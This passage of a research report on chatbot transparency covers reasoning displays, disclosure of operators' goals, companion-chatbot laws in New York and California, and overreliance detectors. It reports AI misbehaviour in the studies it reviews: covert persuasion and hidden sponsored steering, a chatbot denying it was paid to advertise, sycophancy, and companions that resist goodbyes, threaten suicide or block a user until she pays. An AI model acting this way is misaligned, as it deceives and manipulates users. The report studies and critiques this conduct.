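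Students correctly judged 73.5 per cent of the solutions shown as text and between 80.6 and 85.6 per cent of those in the other formats, with the diagram highest. Finding the faulty step is a better test, because nine of every ten solutions contained an error and someone who rejected everything would have scored 90 per cent on the first measure. Students located the faulty step 66.1 per cent of the time with text, 79.3 per cent with coloured steps, 80.1 per cent with code and 85.2 per cent with the diagram. They were no slower with the new formats.

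These solutions had only four to seven steps. A real trace can be far longer and may digress, so software would first have to identify the steps. It could drop the important one or introduce a mistake, as the summary of the integral did.

Software could also look for missing steps, but like readers, it can miss them. When Park and colleagues asked one model a generic question about errors, it found 31 per cent of the omissions. Given a list of error types, it found 79 per cent without raising more false alarms. Asking specifically about missing steps raised this to 90 per cent, but the model then also wrongly flagged half of the sound reasoning. A display could instead show such specific questions to readers, though Park and colleagues did not test this.

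Readers can compare arguments when they see both sides. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID after either a debate between AI systems or advice from a single AI. Their final judgments correlated with the truth at 0.41 after the debate and 0.20 after the single adviser. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) make a similar claim about people in the title of their paper, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

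An argument against an answer is not always evidence that the answer is wrong. R1 had solved the integral correctly, but the case against its answer listed mistakes that someone might make, such as getting −1 instead of 1 partway through. R1 had made none of them. A reader who could not check the calculation might reject the right answer because of the list.

Other designs let users edit the reasoning. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Hippo, which arranges a model's reasoning as a hierarchy of topics that users can change before the model answers. In a study with 16 people, Hippo helped them spot and interrupt faulty reasoning and steer the model towards answers that suited them. *Co-CoT* (2025) proposes doing the same through ordinary chat, and *Deep Interaction* (2026) describes an invited trial of editable reasoning on a public platform.

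Editing the reasoning also lets users run a rough version of Lanham's test. If someone deletes a step and the answer stays the same, the answer probably didn't depend on that step. But users can just as easily delete what they don't want to hear. Someone asking about a quarrel could remove every point in the other person's favour, and would then get a more flattering answer with tidier reasons.

### Emotional and advisory conversations

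In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) tested visible "thinking" with 234 people who wanted help with a personal problem. Each person described a habit they wanted to change and, separately, a situation that had caused difficult feelings. The chatbot replied to each description with one short suggestion. For five seconds before each reply, one group saw a statement promising empathy, another saw one promising expert guidance, and a control group saw neither.

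The researchers had GPT-4o write these statements to describe the chatbot's values, so they were not a reasoning trace. GPT-4o generated the suggestions from the same instructions in all three groups, but users judged the chatbot differently. The promise of empathy raised the chatbot's perceived empathy from 45.8 to 55.6 out of 100 and its perceived warmth from 4.01 to 4.71 out of 7. The promise of expertise raised a combined score for understanding and trust from 61.7 to 71.6. Neither promise significantly affected how competent the chatbot seemed or whether people wanted to use it again.

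One participant thought the expert statement confirmed that the advice came from what the chatbot "considered reliable sources", but GPT-4o had only followed an instruction to sound expert. Other participants were disappointed because the suggestion was less personal than the displayed thinking had led them to expect.

Cox and colleagues also describe an earlier mental health chatbot that displayed short reflections such as "That makes me sad" before its replies. People found it more empathetic too. Neither experiment used a real reasoning trace or tested whether users could recognise bad advice, so both are better evidence of how thinking displays persuade people than of how they inform them.

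In these conversations, a real trace could give the user good reason to distrust a reply that took their side, for example if the trace contained "the partner has a point, but the user wants support". Its remarks about the user might also hurt them, as some of TalkTuner's labels did. And the user's wishes might influence the reply without appearing in the trace, as in the hint tests.

Readers may also miss faults in the reasoning they are shown. Someone who has just been told they were right will probably agree with the verdict, and people who agreed with a verdict noticed fewer errors in the reasoning. Flattering advice often goes wrong by leaving something out, and Park's participants missed omissions more often than other errors. Researchers could test whether the trace helps by repeating the experiment of Cheng and colleagues, in which people discussed a real conflict with a sycophantic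 chatbot, and showing some participants the full trace. If it helps, those participants should be less sure that they were in the right and more willing to apologise.

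## Telling users what a chatbot is trying to achieve

The company or researcher that sets up a chatbot usually knows something about its purpose that the user does not. A shop may have told it to recommend certain products, or a campaign may have told it to argue for a policy. In experiments published in 2026, disclosing such a purpose halved one chatbot's influence but barely reduced another's.

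### Three meanings of "goal"

A chatbot's goal can mean the operator's instructions, the behaviour that training rewarded, or an aim represented inside the model.

Operators usually write their instructions in the system prompt. An interface can show these truthfully today by quoting them.

Goals learned in training are harder to disclose, because developers know which replies they rewarded but may not know what the model learned as a result. People in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues rated sycophantic replies as better, so a developer that rewards highly rated replies could unintentionally train a chatbot to flatter users. Even if the developer accurately published what it rewarded, users still wouldn't know what the chatbot was trying to achieve in their own conversation.

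An internal aim would be a representation of some outcome, such as keeping the user talking, that the model uses to select its words. Designers don't yet have a reliable way to show users such an aim. A persona vector may indicate that a reply will be flattering, but flattery could serve many aims or none, and a reasoning trace may leave the aim out.

A chatbot's behaviour can differ from its instructions even in a simple case. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) told two OpenAI models to work advertisements into their replies. When users asked for the advertisements to stop, GPT-3.5 struggled to drop them, while GPT-4o put the user's request first. A screen quoting the instructions would have been accurate for both models but a poor guide to what GPT-4o did.

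### A month with Day

In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) described a companion chatbot named Day that followed hidden strategies, which they later revealed to its users. The 22 participants, whose average age was 24, chatted with Day over an average of 26 days (range 7 to 52). They had to complete only eight five-minute sessions but spent an average of 3.4 hours in conversation.

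Day's instructions alternated between two strategies. Under the "vertical" strategy, it asked probing questions and stayed on a subject even if the user tried to avoid it. Under the "horizontal" strategy, it followed the user's cues, switched topics at random and was supposed to "get bored". The researchers changed Day from vertical to horizontal on 22 July 2025 and back a month later, so 18 participants used both versions.

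Before each session, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro read the person's whole chat history and wrote a psychological profile, a list of memories, advice on how to talk to them, and goals for the conversation. One goal was to understand why a participant felt guilty. Claude Sonnet 4 then wrote Day's replies with this plan in its instructions.

Participants knew they would be talking to a chatbot that imitates a person, but not that it had a strategy. Even so, 11 of them said Day sometimes seemed to have its own agenda, mainly because it asked so many questions. One said she was just responding to Day, "who had more control". Four liked that it took the initiative.

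In a 40-minute interview, participants first reread their own chats, then looked at excerpts from other people's, and at the end saw the profile, memories, advice and goals that Gemini had written about them.

All 22 participants saw their conversations differently afterwards. One had believed that Day had learned not to dig deeper with them, then realised that the horizontal version never dug deeper with anyone. Another said the result made her think Day had been "the mastermind of our conversation". Eleven became more critical of moments when Day had seemed to adapt to them. But 16 still thought Day had responded to them meaningfully, and participants kept saying that Day "wanted depth".

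Users disagreed about whether the information was useful. Twelve wanted controls, such as a way to stop Day from asking deep questions when they were tired. One compared Day to a vacuum cleaner, which people can use without knowing how it works. Another preferred not to know, because he would have kept looking for hooks in the conversation.

The study is good evidence that people can use a chatbot for weeks without working out its instructions. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of a live display, because participants learned of the strategies only after they had finished chatting. The study had no comparison group, and everyone saw the goals together with a detailed psychological profile, which may have caused much of the reaction. The participants were mostly young and educated, and they knew that researchers might read their messages.

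The reveal also did not explain everything Day had done. Day sometimes refused requests, and participants took this as Day setting its own boundaries. Yun and colleagues, who built Day, could not tell whether the refusals came from instructions added by Anthropic or from Claude's training, so users had little chance of telling either.

### Companions that resist goodbyes

Day's strategies served a research project, whereas commercial companions earn money when people keep using them. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions as young adults, 13 of whom also shared excerpts from their chats.

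Most of the pressure to stay was mild. The companions ended nearly every message with a question. One man told his companion that he felt down, talked about it and said he felt better. The conversation might have ended there, but the companion asked whether he felt "a soft warmth, or just relief" and offered to keep sweet-talking him. Another user mentioned being tired of studying, and his companion said it wondered if he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He then tried to find out what was worrying it.

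Some companions went much further. When one woman tried to end the relationship, hers threatened suicide, which frightened her even though she knew it wasn't a person. Another woman's companion blocked her during arguments. She used up her free messages trying to win it back and then had to pay for more.

These conversations show what an undisclosed aim to keep users might look like, but they cannot establish that the companies had one. The companion that threatened suicide was a character another user had based on someone in a book who had a mental illness, so its possessiveness may have come from the character description. Constant questions don't prove a commercial motive either, since Day asked them too. The case of the woman who ended up at a paywall offers the clearest link to money, but Chen and Hiniker relied on users' accounts and selected excerpts, which could not show what instructions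 the operators had given the companions.

If a companion learned in training to beg people to stay, users would find nothing wrong in its system prompt even if its operator published the whole thing. A more useful notice might report behaviour, such as how often the companion tried to prolong the conversation when testers said goodbye. That figure would be informative whatever caused the behaviour. An operator that had measured it could also fix the problem, and Chen and Hiniker recommend that companions let people leave.

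### Labels on sponsored recommendations

Shopping is easier to study because researchers can decide which products the chatbot should promote and count how many people choose them. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 American readers to choose an e-book from a catalogue of 5,495. The software randomly selected a fifth of the books each person saw and marked them as sponsored. Some participants used a search engine, and the others talked to a chatbot running on one of five recent models.

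| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listing sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listing sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

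Participants who noticed steering named the books they thought the chatbot was promoting, and their detection score was the share of those books that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no steering scored zero. The score doubled with the warning and labels but remained low. Some people may have seen the labels without taking them as evidence that the chatbot was biased.

The labels made little difference to what people chose. The drop of 5.7 percentage points was not statistically significant, and the margin of error runs from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1. The labelled and unlabelled versions also ran about three weeks apart. The experiment is therefore evidence against a large benefit from labels, but a modest one is still possible.

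One likely reason for the weak effect is that much of the persuasion concerned books without a label. The chatbots added caveats to the unsponsored books or described them flatly, and these tactics were more strongly associated with people choosing a sponsored book than praise for the sponsored book was. A "Sponsored" label doesn't show that the chatbot is describing the other books less favorably. Some chatbots also presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

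It is less clear whether the steering left anyone worse off. The sponsored books were chosen at random, and people in all five groups were about equally likely to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. But after the researchers explained the experiment, the share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points in all three groups whose chatbot had promoted books. The fall was just as large among people who had seen the labels, so they seem to have learned something from the explanation that they had not learned from the labels.

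Users can also miss a label. In the earlier experiment by Tang and colleagues, 179 people used a chatbot for tasks such as planning a trip, and for some of them the screen included a small "Sponsored" link in the corner. About half of them missed the link, and only three or four clicked on it (the paper gives both numbers). The disclosure lowered trust and made people less willing to follow the chatbot's suggestions, but the experiment did not test whether it changed what they bought.

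About 18 participants asked the chatbot about the advertising instead. One reported that the chatbot denied being paid to advertise. People naturally ask questions in conversation, so it is a serious failure if the chatbot contradicts its label. Operators may find this hard to prevent, since *Disclosure By Design* (2026) found that longer role-play instructions made models less likely to disclose even that they were AI.

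Some companies leave the chatbot's answer unchanged and add the advertisement as a separate component. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites 2026 documents from OpenAI and Perplexity, which runs an AI search service, for this approach. The benchmark does not report how prominently each company labels the advertisement or how many users notice.

The benchmark instead compares four positions for an advertisement, using 258 conversations in versions with and without a "Sponsored" label. The label shifted readers' preference towards placing the advertisement at the end of the answer. Readers tended to prefer positions where the advertisement was less visible, so a company that followed their preferences could make its disclosure easier to miss. Because readers compared versions side by side, their preferences are poor evidence of what they would notice or buy in ordinary use.

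Separating advertisements from answers still looks more promising than labelling a chatbot's sales talk. In the e-book experiment, 26.8 per cent of people chose a sponsored book when the chatbot described every book neutrally, compared with 55.5 per cent when it promoted some books openly. Removing the instruction to persuade reduced sponsored choices far more than disclosing it did. But users would have to trust that the advertiser had not influenced the answer, which a label on the separate advertisement cannot prove.

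### Notices of persuasive intent

A fuller disclosure worked much better in an experiment on politics. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. They instructed the chatbot to persuade people with facts and evidence and to hide that goal. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of two to six turns.

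Support rose by an average of 12.6 points in the group that saw no notice. A second group saw a label marking the content as AI-generated, which made no meaningful difference. The third group saw the same label on a card that also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to conceal its aim. Support in this group rose by 6.3 points.

The third group had taken in the information. They were more aware that someone had tried to persuade them, argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative. They also wrote slightly more messages than the group without a notice, so they had not given up on the chat.

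This is close to a test of publishing a system prompt, but the card was much easier to use than a prompt on a company's website would be, because it quoted the relevant instructions and appeared just before the conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that they tested the persuasive aim, the method and the order to conceal together, so they can't say which part mattered. None of these experiments tested publishing a full system prompt where users would have to look for it.

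The political notice reduced the chatbot's influence much more than the e-book labels did. The notice cut the shift in attitudes by half. In the e-book experiment, 20 per cent of people would have chosen a sponsored book by chance. Promotion added about 41 points to that without labels and 36 points with them, a reduction of around 14 per cent. The notice may have worked better because people learned which way the chatbot would push and how. But people may also guard their political opinions more carefully than their choice of novel, and the two experiments are too different to settle the question.

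Quoting the instructions would probably have helped the e-book buyers less, because the researchers had told the chatbots to promote certain books, but the models came up with talking down the others on their own. A display would have to identify such tactics as they appeared. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) reports a test of an interface designed to expose a chatbot's manipulative tactics. People who used it trusted the chatbot's intentions much less. Even after everyone had learned the chatbot's real incentive, the interface's users rated its advice 0.34 to 0.51 standard deviations lower than the control group did. But PaperTrail's users showed that people can lose trust in a system and still keep most of its output.

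### Whether knowing the goal protects people

Reducing a chatbot's influence protects people only if the influence was bad for them. The political chatbot had instructions to use facts and evidence, so some participants who resisted it may have dismissed sound arguments. A better test would show everyone the same notice, but give some people accurate arguments and others misleading ones. If the notice reduced belief in both kinds of argument equally, it would have made people more suspicious without helping them tell good arguments from bad.

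The notice also made people less accepting of the methods used by the campaign behind the chatbot, and they supported stronger penalties against it. An honest health agency might therefore lose support by disclosing its purpose, while a dishonest operator could avoid that loss by claiming a harmless one. For this reason, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

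The effect might be larger in everyday use, because people could read the notice and leave at once, whereas participants had to complete at least two rounds of conversation. It might also be smaller, because people who see the same notice every day may stop paying attention to it.

There is the least evidence about companion chatbots, where the harm may be greatest. None of these experiments tested the effect of telling people in a relationship with a chatbot that its operator wanted to keep them talking. Day's users kept describing the chatbot's wishes after reading its instructions, so knowing the operator's aim may not weaken users' attachment. Researchers could test this by showing half of a companion's users a notice about that aim when they say goodbye, then comparing how long both groups stay and how they are doing a month later.

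## Reminders and break notices in companion chatbots

New York and California already require companion chatbots to display a notice that the user is not talking to a person. New York's law covers every user, while California's is aimed mainly at minors. Both laws are based on the idea that people will become less attached to a chatbot if they keep in mind that it isn't a person. Two researchers who study these attachments argue that the notices may have little effect and could make some lonely users feel worse.

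### What the laws require

According to the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), an operator must give a "clear and conspicuous" notice, spoken or written, that the user is not communicating with a human. The notice must appear at the start of an interaction, although once a day is enough, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. According to the governor's announcement, reposted as Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*, the purpose is to "interrupt extended use".

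The rule applies only to some chatbots. AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), an archived copy of the law, defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained human relationship. The system must remember earlier conversations, ask emotional questions unprompted, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. The definition excludes systems designed and marketed mainly for research, technical help or efficiency, so a general assistant may fall outside it even if someone confides in it every night. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites American surveys in which 10 per cent of adults used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4 per cent for companionship.

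California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, has a broader definition but a weaker duty towards adults. Under the text in LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025), it covers systems that can meet a user's social needs, but operators must tell adults that the chatbot is AI only if a reasonable person would otherwise think they were talking to a human. The operator of an app advertised as "your AI friend" could argue that no reasonable person would think this, so no notice is required. If operators know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is AI and to take a break.

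An earlier, much stronger draft gave every user the three-hour notice, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. It also required operators to take reasonable steps to stop companions from encouraging more use, which might have covered companions that try to keep users talking after they say goodbye. The final text contains neither provision.

In September 2026 California replaced the rules for minors. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reports that the governor signed SB 1119. The bill is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. His parents are suing OpenAI, which publicly supported the bill.

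Adam's Law still requires reminders but relies much more on limits. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* lists default settings that stop a child's session after an hour and cap daily use at two hours. They also turn off push notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, though the memory setting has some exceptions for users aged 16 and over. Only a parent can change these defaults. Operators must determine users' ages or apply the children's protections to everyone, whereas SB 243 protected minors only if the operator knew their age.

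| | New York | California, SB 243 | California, Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must get a notice | All users | Known minors, and adults who might be misled | Children |
| What it must convey | The user is not talking to a human | The chatbot is artificial; minors should also take a break | The user is dealing with an AI system |
| How often | At the start, and at least every three hours | At least every three hours for known minors; no interval for adults | Periodically during extended use |
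| Default time limit | None | None | One hour at a stretch, two hours a day |
| Date | In force 5 November 2025 | In force 1 January 2026 | Signed 10 September 2026 |

New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Under SB 243, an injured user can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

### How often a three-hour clock would go off

Many users would probably never see a three-hour notice. Nguyen and colleagues analysed conversations donated for research by users of the companion services Character.AI and Replika. Half of the donors contributed no more than 47 messages, including the chatbot's. At the average message lengths in the collection, that is about 1,400 words, which most people could type and read in well under an hour.

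Even the users of Day, the research companion with hidden strategies, mostly talked to it for only a few hours over several weeks, so few of them are likely to have talked for three hours without a break. New York's daily notice at the start of a conversation would have reached them more often than a three-hour reminder.

New York's law does not define a "continuing" interaction. If someone talks for two hours, eats dinner and talks for another two, an operator might count one long interaction or two short ones. An operator that restarted the timer after every pause would show very few notices.

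Showing reminders at long intervals makes some sense, because lawmakers expect trouble from heavy use. In the donated conversations, a few people accounted for most of the behaviour that worried the researchers. But hours of use are a crude measure of risk, since one person can spend three cheerful hours on a fantasy story and another can have a crisis within ten minutes.

### Whether users forget what they are talking to

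The case for reminders depends on the assumption that people become attached partly because they forget the chatbot is a machine. If so, reminding them should weaken the attachment, or at least make them think before following the chatbot's advice.

Research on companion users gives this theory little support. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 17,053 quotations from Reddit posts that a language model had classified as probably relevant to teenagers. The posters described guilt, obligation, grief and distress over companions they knew were artificial. The researchers had searched for posts about attachment and overuse, and nobody verified the posters' ages, so the study can't be used to estimate how common these feelings are among teenagers. It does show that people can have them while knowing that the chatbot is artificial.

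In one conversation studied by Nguyen and colleagues, a man told his Replika companion that his wife of twenty years had cheated on him, and it responded by asking his name. He angrily told it to pretend to be human for once. A notice that it was not human would have restated what he was already complaining about.

Psychologists knew about attachments of this kind long before chatbots existed. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to work on parasocial relationships, the one-sided bonds that audiences form with people on television. Unlike a television presenter, a companion chatbot can answer its user. Other research from the 1980s and 1990s found that people were polite to computers without thinking about it. Their politeness did not depend on believing the computer was human, so correcting that belief might not change it.

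Hwang and colleagues also followed 110 companion users who talked once a week, for four weeks, to a plain chatbot built for the study. At first the users saw it quite differently from their own companions, but from the third week their views of the two began to converge. This suggests that people who have a companion can quickly come to see another chatbot in much the same way, even one designed with little character. The study can't show how attachment starts, because all the participants already used companions.

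In the same research, companions' impact was most strongly associated with how capable of thinking and acting they seemed, how much users felt they were in a social relationship, and how engaged users were. A notice that the chatbot is not human would not make it less responsive. Adam's Law switches off the chatbot's memory by default for most children, which more directly targets what sustains a relationship, since remembered conversations give the user and the chatbot a shared past. Losing that memory could also upset children who already have a companion, because users often experience forgotten details as a disruption of the relationship.

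The theory may hold better for people who are new to chatbots, for young children, and for anyone whose chatbot claims to be a person. Role-play instructions can make a model less likely to admit that it is an AI, but a notice outside the conversation discloses this regardless of what the model writes. Preventing deception is a good reason to show a notice at the start, but a much weaker reason to repeat it every three hours to someone who already knew.

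### The argument that reminders can do harm

Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, argued against mandatory reminders in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their argument. They accept that reminders may be useful in some situations, but think it is a mistake to expect much from them when users have knowingly chosen to talk to a chatbot.

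One of their concerns is that reminders could strengthen attachment. People often confide in a chatbot because they believe that, since it isn't human, it won't judge them or spread their secrets. Confiding makes people feel closer to the listener. A reminder that the chatbot isn't human could therefore draw attention to what makes it easy to confide in. The two researchers also warned that intimate disclosures to a chatbot lack the protection they would have with a doctor or lawyer, according to the Milwaukee radio station WUWM (2026).

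Reminders could also distress users. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo cite research on a "bittersweet paradox", in which people draw comfort from a chatbot but are saddened by knowing it isn't human. In the donated conversations, a woman discussing the possible loss of her boyfriend wrote that she felt sad to be talking to an AI, because it seemed she had nobody else to turn to. No notice had prompted this thought. One might well have made her feel worse, and it probably wouldn't have given her someone else to talk to.

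Their gravest concern is suicide. They suggest that reminding users that a companion does not exist in their world might encourage thoughts of leaving that world to join it. They point to the last message of a young person who died by suicide, which expressed a wish of this kind. The message is evidence that such a wish occurs, but not that a reminder would produce it, and deaths this rare would be very hard to study in an experiment.

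The argument shares a weakness with the laws it criticises. If users already know that their companion is a machine, a reminder gives them no new information, so it is not obvious why it should hurt any more than help. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's argument depends on the notice bringing that fact to mind at a painful moment. This is plausible for sadness, since people can know something all day and feel it only when someone mentions it. It is less convincing as an explanation of why users would confide more, because someone already telling a chatbot their troubles probably doesn't need reminding that it won't gossip.

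The studies the two researchers cite are also about what users know and feel rather than how they respond to a notice. The researchers recognise this gap and want studies of when to send reminders and when to withhold them. According to Michigan State University (2026), they also want to know how reminders affect emotional dependence and which wording works best.

Others favour more reminders. An opinion article in Undark (2025), published five months before the paper, called for frequent notices during a conversation instead of a single disclosure. It also argued that a chatbot should change its behaviour when it detects despair, signs of psychosis or talk of self-harm, for example by ceasing to echo delusions and directing the user to human support.

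The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because an operator could tell a user where to find help during a crisis and wait for a calmer moment to remind them that their companion is not real. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also expect reminders to be less harmful when the conversation is less intense. A three-hour timer runs regardless of what is being discussed, so a notice could appear right after a user has described wanting to die.

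### What would count as evidence

In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment on political persuasion, the label that only marked content as AI-generated made no meaningful difference. That fits the view that people gain little from being told what they already know. But the participants had one short conversation about a policy with a chatbot they had no attachment to, so the result is weak evidence about people who talk to a companion every night.

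Companion notices need a trial that tests their parts separately. The California reminder for minors had two messages, that the chatbot is artificial and that the user should take a break. If teenagers logged off sooner after seeing it, the suggestion to take a break might be the only cause. Operators could randomly assign users to see only that suggestion, only the statement that the chatbot is artificial, both, or neither. They would then need to compare loneliness and dependence months later as well as session length, because a user who logs off early but feels worse has not benefited. They would also have to report results separately for isolated users, since an average could hide harm to the group that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry about most.

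From July 2027, SB 243 requires operators to tell the state each year how many times they referred users to crisis services and to describe their procedures for handling suicidal thoughts. The law limits the reports to that information, so they will not include how many break reminders users saw, whether anyone took a break, or what happened to the people referred. A rise in referrals could mean more users in crisis, better detection or more false alarms.

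Time limits need testing too. A limit works even if a child ignores every notice, but it may cut off a helpful conversation or send the child to a chatbot with no limit. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping, according to work cited by Nguyen and colleagues. Those users lost the app permanently, so their reactions were probably stronger than what an attached child would feel on reaching a daily one-hour limit, but they are a reason to measure distress as well as time spent on the app.

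### Notices triggered by the conversation

Both states already require one notice that depends on what the user writes. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm, the operator must refer them to a crisis service. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection* describes an experiment that shows why this is needed. Researchers sent more than 1,000 crisis messages to five companion apps and judged more than half of the replies unhelpful or risky.

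A referral may still fail if the user can't act on it. In one donated conversation, a chatbot encouraged a young woman to see a therapist. She replied that she couldn't afford one, was beginning to hate herself and didn't want to go on living as she was. The suggestion was sensible, but it reminded her of help she couldn't get. Suggesting a free crisis line would at least have avoided the problem of cost.

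Nguyen and colleagues tried to detect trouble earlier. They listed 14 behaviours that might indicate emotional overreliance, which they define as reliance that becomes compulsive, excludes other people or reduces a person's independence. One is deference, or letting the chatbot decide emotional questions, such as whether the user is overreacting to a partner. Others include claiming that only the chatbot can meet one's needs and becoming distressed when it seems not to care.

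The team separately listed 35 harms, from sadness to divorce, and counted a harm only if it was clearly linked to the AI. Three to five people coded each conversation and excluded those that were purely role-play, which left 114 conversations from 110 adults.

At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63.2 per cent of the conversations, but in 9.8 per cent of the users' messages. Five conversations contained 61 per cent of the messages with these behaviours. Harm appeared in 12 conversations (10.5 per cent).

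The figure of 63.2 per cent is not an estimate of how many users have a problem, because the two most frequent behaviours, talking about one's private life and treating the AI as a genuine companion, are ordinary reasons for using such an app. The researchers stress that no single behaviour establishes harm. The participants were also volunteers, and their transcripts would show lost sleep or neglected friends only if the volunteers mentioned them.

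The results also do not show that overreliance leads to harm. The team's list of harms includes dependency, which was the harm that most often accompanied emotional dependence on the AI, one of the 14 behaviours. These two categories describe much the same thing, which explains part of the overlap. Other harms came from the chatbot's failures, such as asking the betrayed husband for his name.

The findings support watching for repeated patterns. A timed reminder would appear for the five most affected users just as it would for anyone else who had been online as long, while a detector could respond to what they wrote. Measured persona drift might also trigger a notice, since it concerns the chatbot's behaviour rather than the user's.

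### How accurate the detectors are

To detect the behaviours automatically, Nguyen and colleagues gave three openly released language models a separate question for each one. They scored the answers with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged messages that really show the behaviour) and recall (the share of such messages that the detector finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

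A perfect detector scores 1. The best setup scored 0.93 for deference, 0.78 for emotional dependence and 0.70 for treating the AI as a genuine companion. Detection of 12 of the 14 behaviours met the researchers' standard, which required a score of at least 0.70 and balanced performance. The detectors never found the other two behaviours, which were returning compulsively and saying that one no longer needed to talk to other people. These would be among the most worrying signs, but the conversations contained only six examples of the two combined.

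A live system would probably do worse. The detectors could read up to five messages after the one they were judging, which a chatbot that has to respond immediately cannot do. The researchers also chose the best of many model and prompt combinations using the same conversations they reported scores for.

The rarity of the behaviours matters even more. In the tests, one message in five showed the target behaviour, but in the full collection only 87 of 12,726 user messages, or about 7 in 1,000, showed deference. Nguyen and colleagues warn that their precision figures do not carry over to such low rates.

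If the deference detector has a precision and a recall of 0.93 in tests where 20 of every 100 messages show deference, it finds about 18.6 of those 20 and wrongly flags about 1.4 of the other 80, a false alarm rate of 1.7 per cent. At the same rates, in 10,000 ordinary messages of which 68 show deference, it would find about 64 of the 68 but wrongly flag about 170 others. Only 27 per cent of its alarms would be right.

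The true figure may be better, because half of the test messages without the behaviour showed some other sign of overreliance, which made them harder than everyday chat to distinguish from messages with the behaviour. But a detector that does very well in a test could still be wrong most of the time in use.

Waiting for several flags before showing a notice would reduce the number shown by mistake. At a false alarm rate of 1.7 per cent, a user who sent 50 messages and never deferred to the chatbot would have a 58 per cent chance of at least one false flag, but only a 5 per cent chance of three or more. These figures assume that errors are independent, but someone who writes affectionately might set off the detector repeatedly. Nguyen and colleagues also recommend responding to recurring patterns instead of single messages, although they have not tested whether such patterns predict later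 harm.

### What a false alarm would cost

The harm from an error depends on what the system does next. Nguyen and colleagues suggest small interventions matched to the behaviour. If a user keeps deferring to the chatbot, it could ask what they think before giving its opinion. If a user claims to need nobody else, it could encourage them to consider other sources of support. A user who got one of these prompts by mistake would lose a few seconds and perhaps feel patronised.

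The researchers propose reminding users who are repeatedly distressed by the relationship that a companion's memory, behaviour or personality may change. Unlike the statutory notice, this could give them information they had not considered. One woman complained that her companion had stopped sending poems and flowers. A warning might have made the change easier for her, or it might have given her something new to fear, so this reminder needs testing as much as the others do.

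Restricting someone's access or alerting another person is much more serious. A false alarm could take away a companion that was helping, or reveal a teenager's private conversation to a parent who is part of the problem. A missed warning could result in a child's death, and Adam's Law requires operators to notify parents in certain cases when a child threatens self-harm. Nguyen and colleagues argue that more intrusive responses should require stronger evidence, and that automated detection alone should not justify a high-stakes response. On that view, a flag could be enough for the chatbot to offer a crisis line, but a person should review the case before anyone contacts the family.

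Detection also requires software to read intimate conversations and keep some record of what it finds. A company that knows which users are becoming dependent could use that knowledge to protect them or to sell them a subscription when they are least able to refuse. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend storing as little data as possible and giving users control over it. A three-hour timer is much less precise, but it requires only the conversation's start time.
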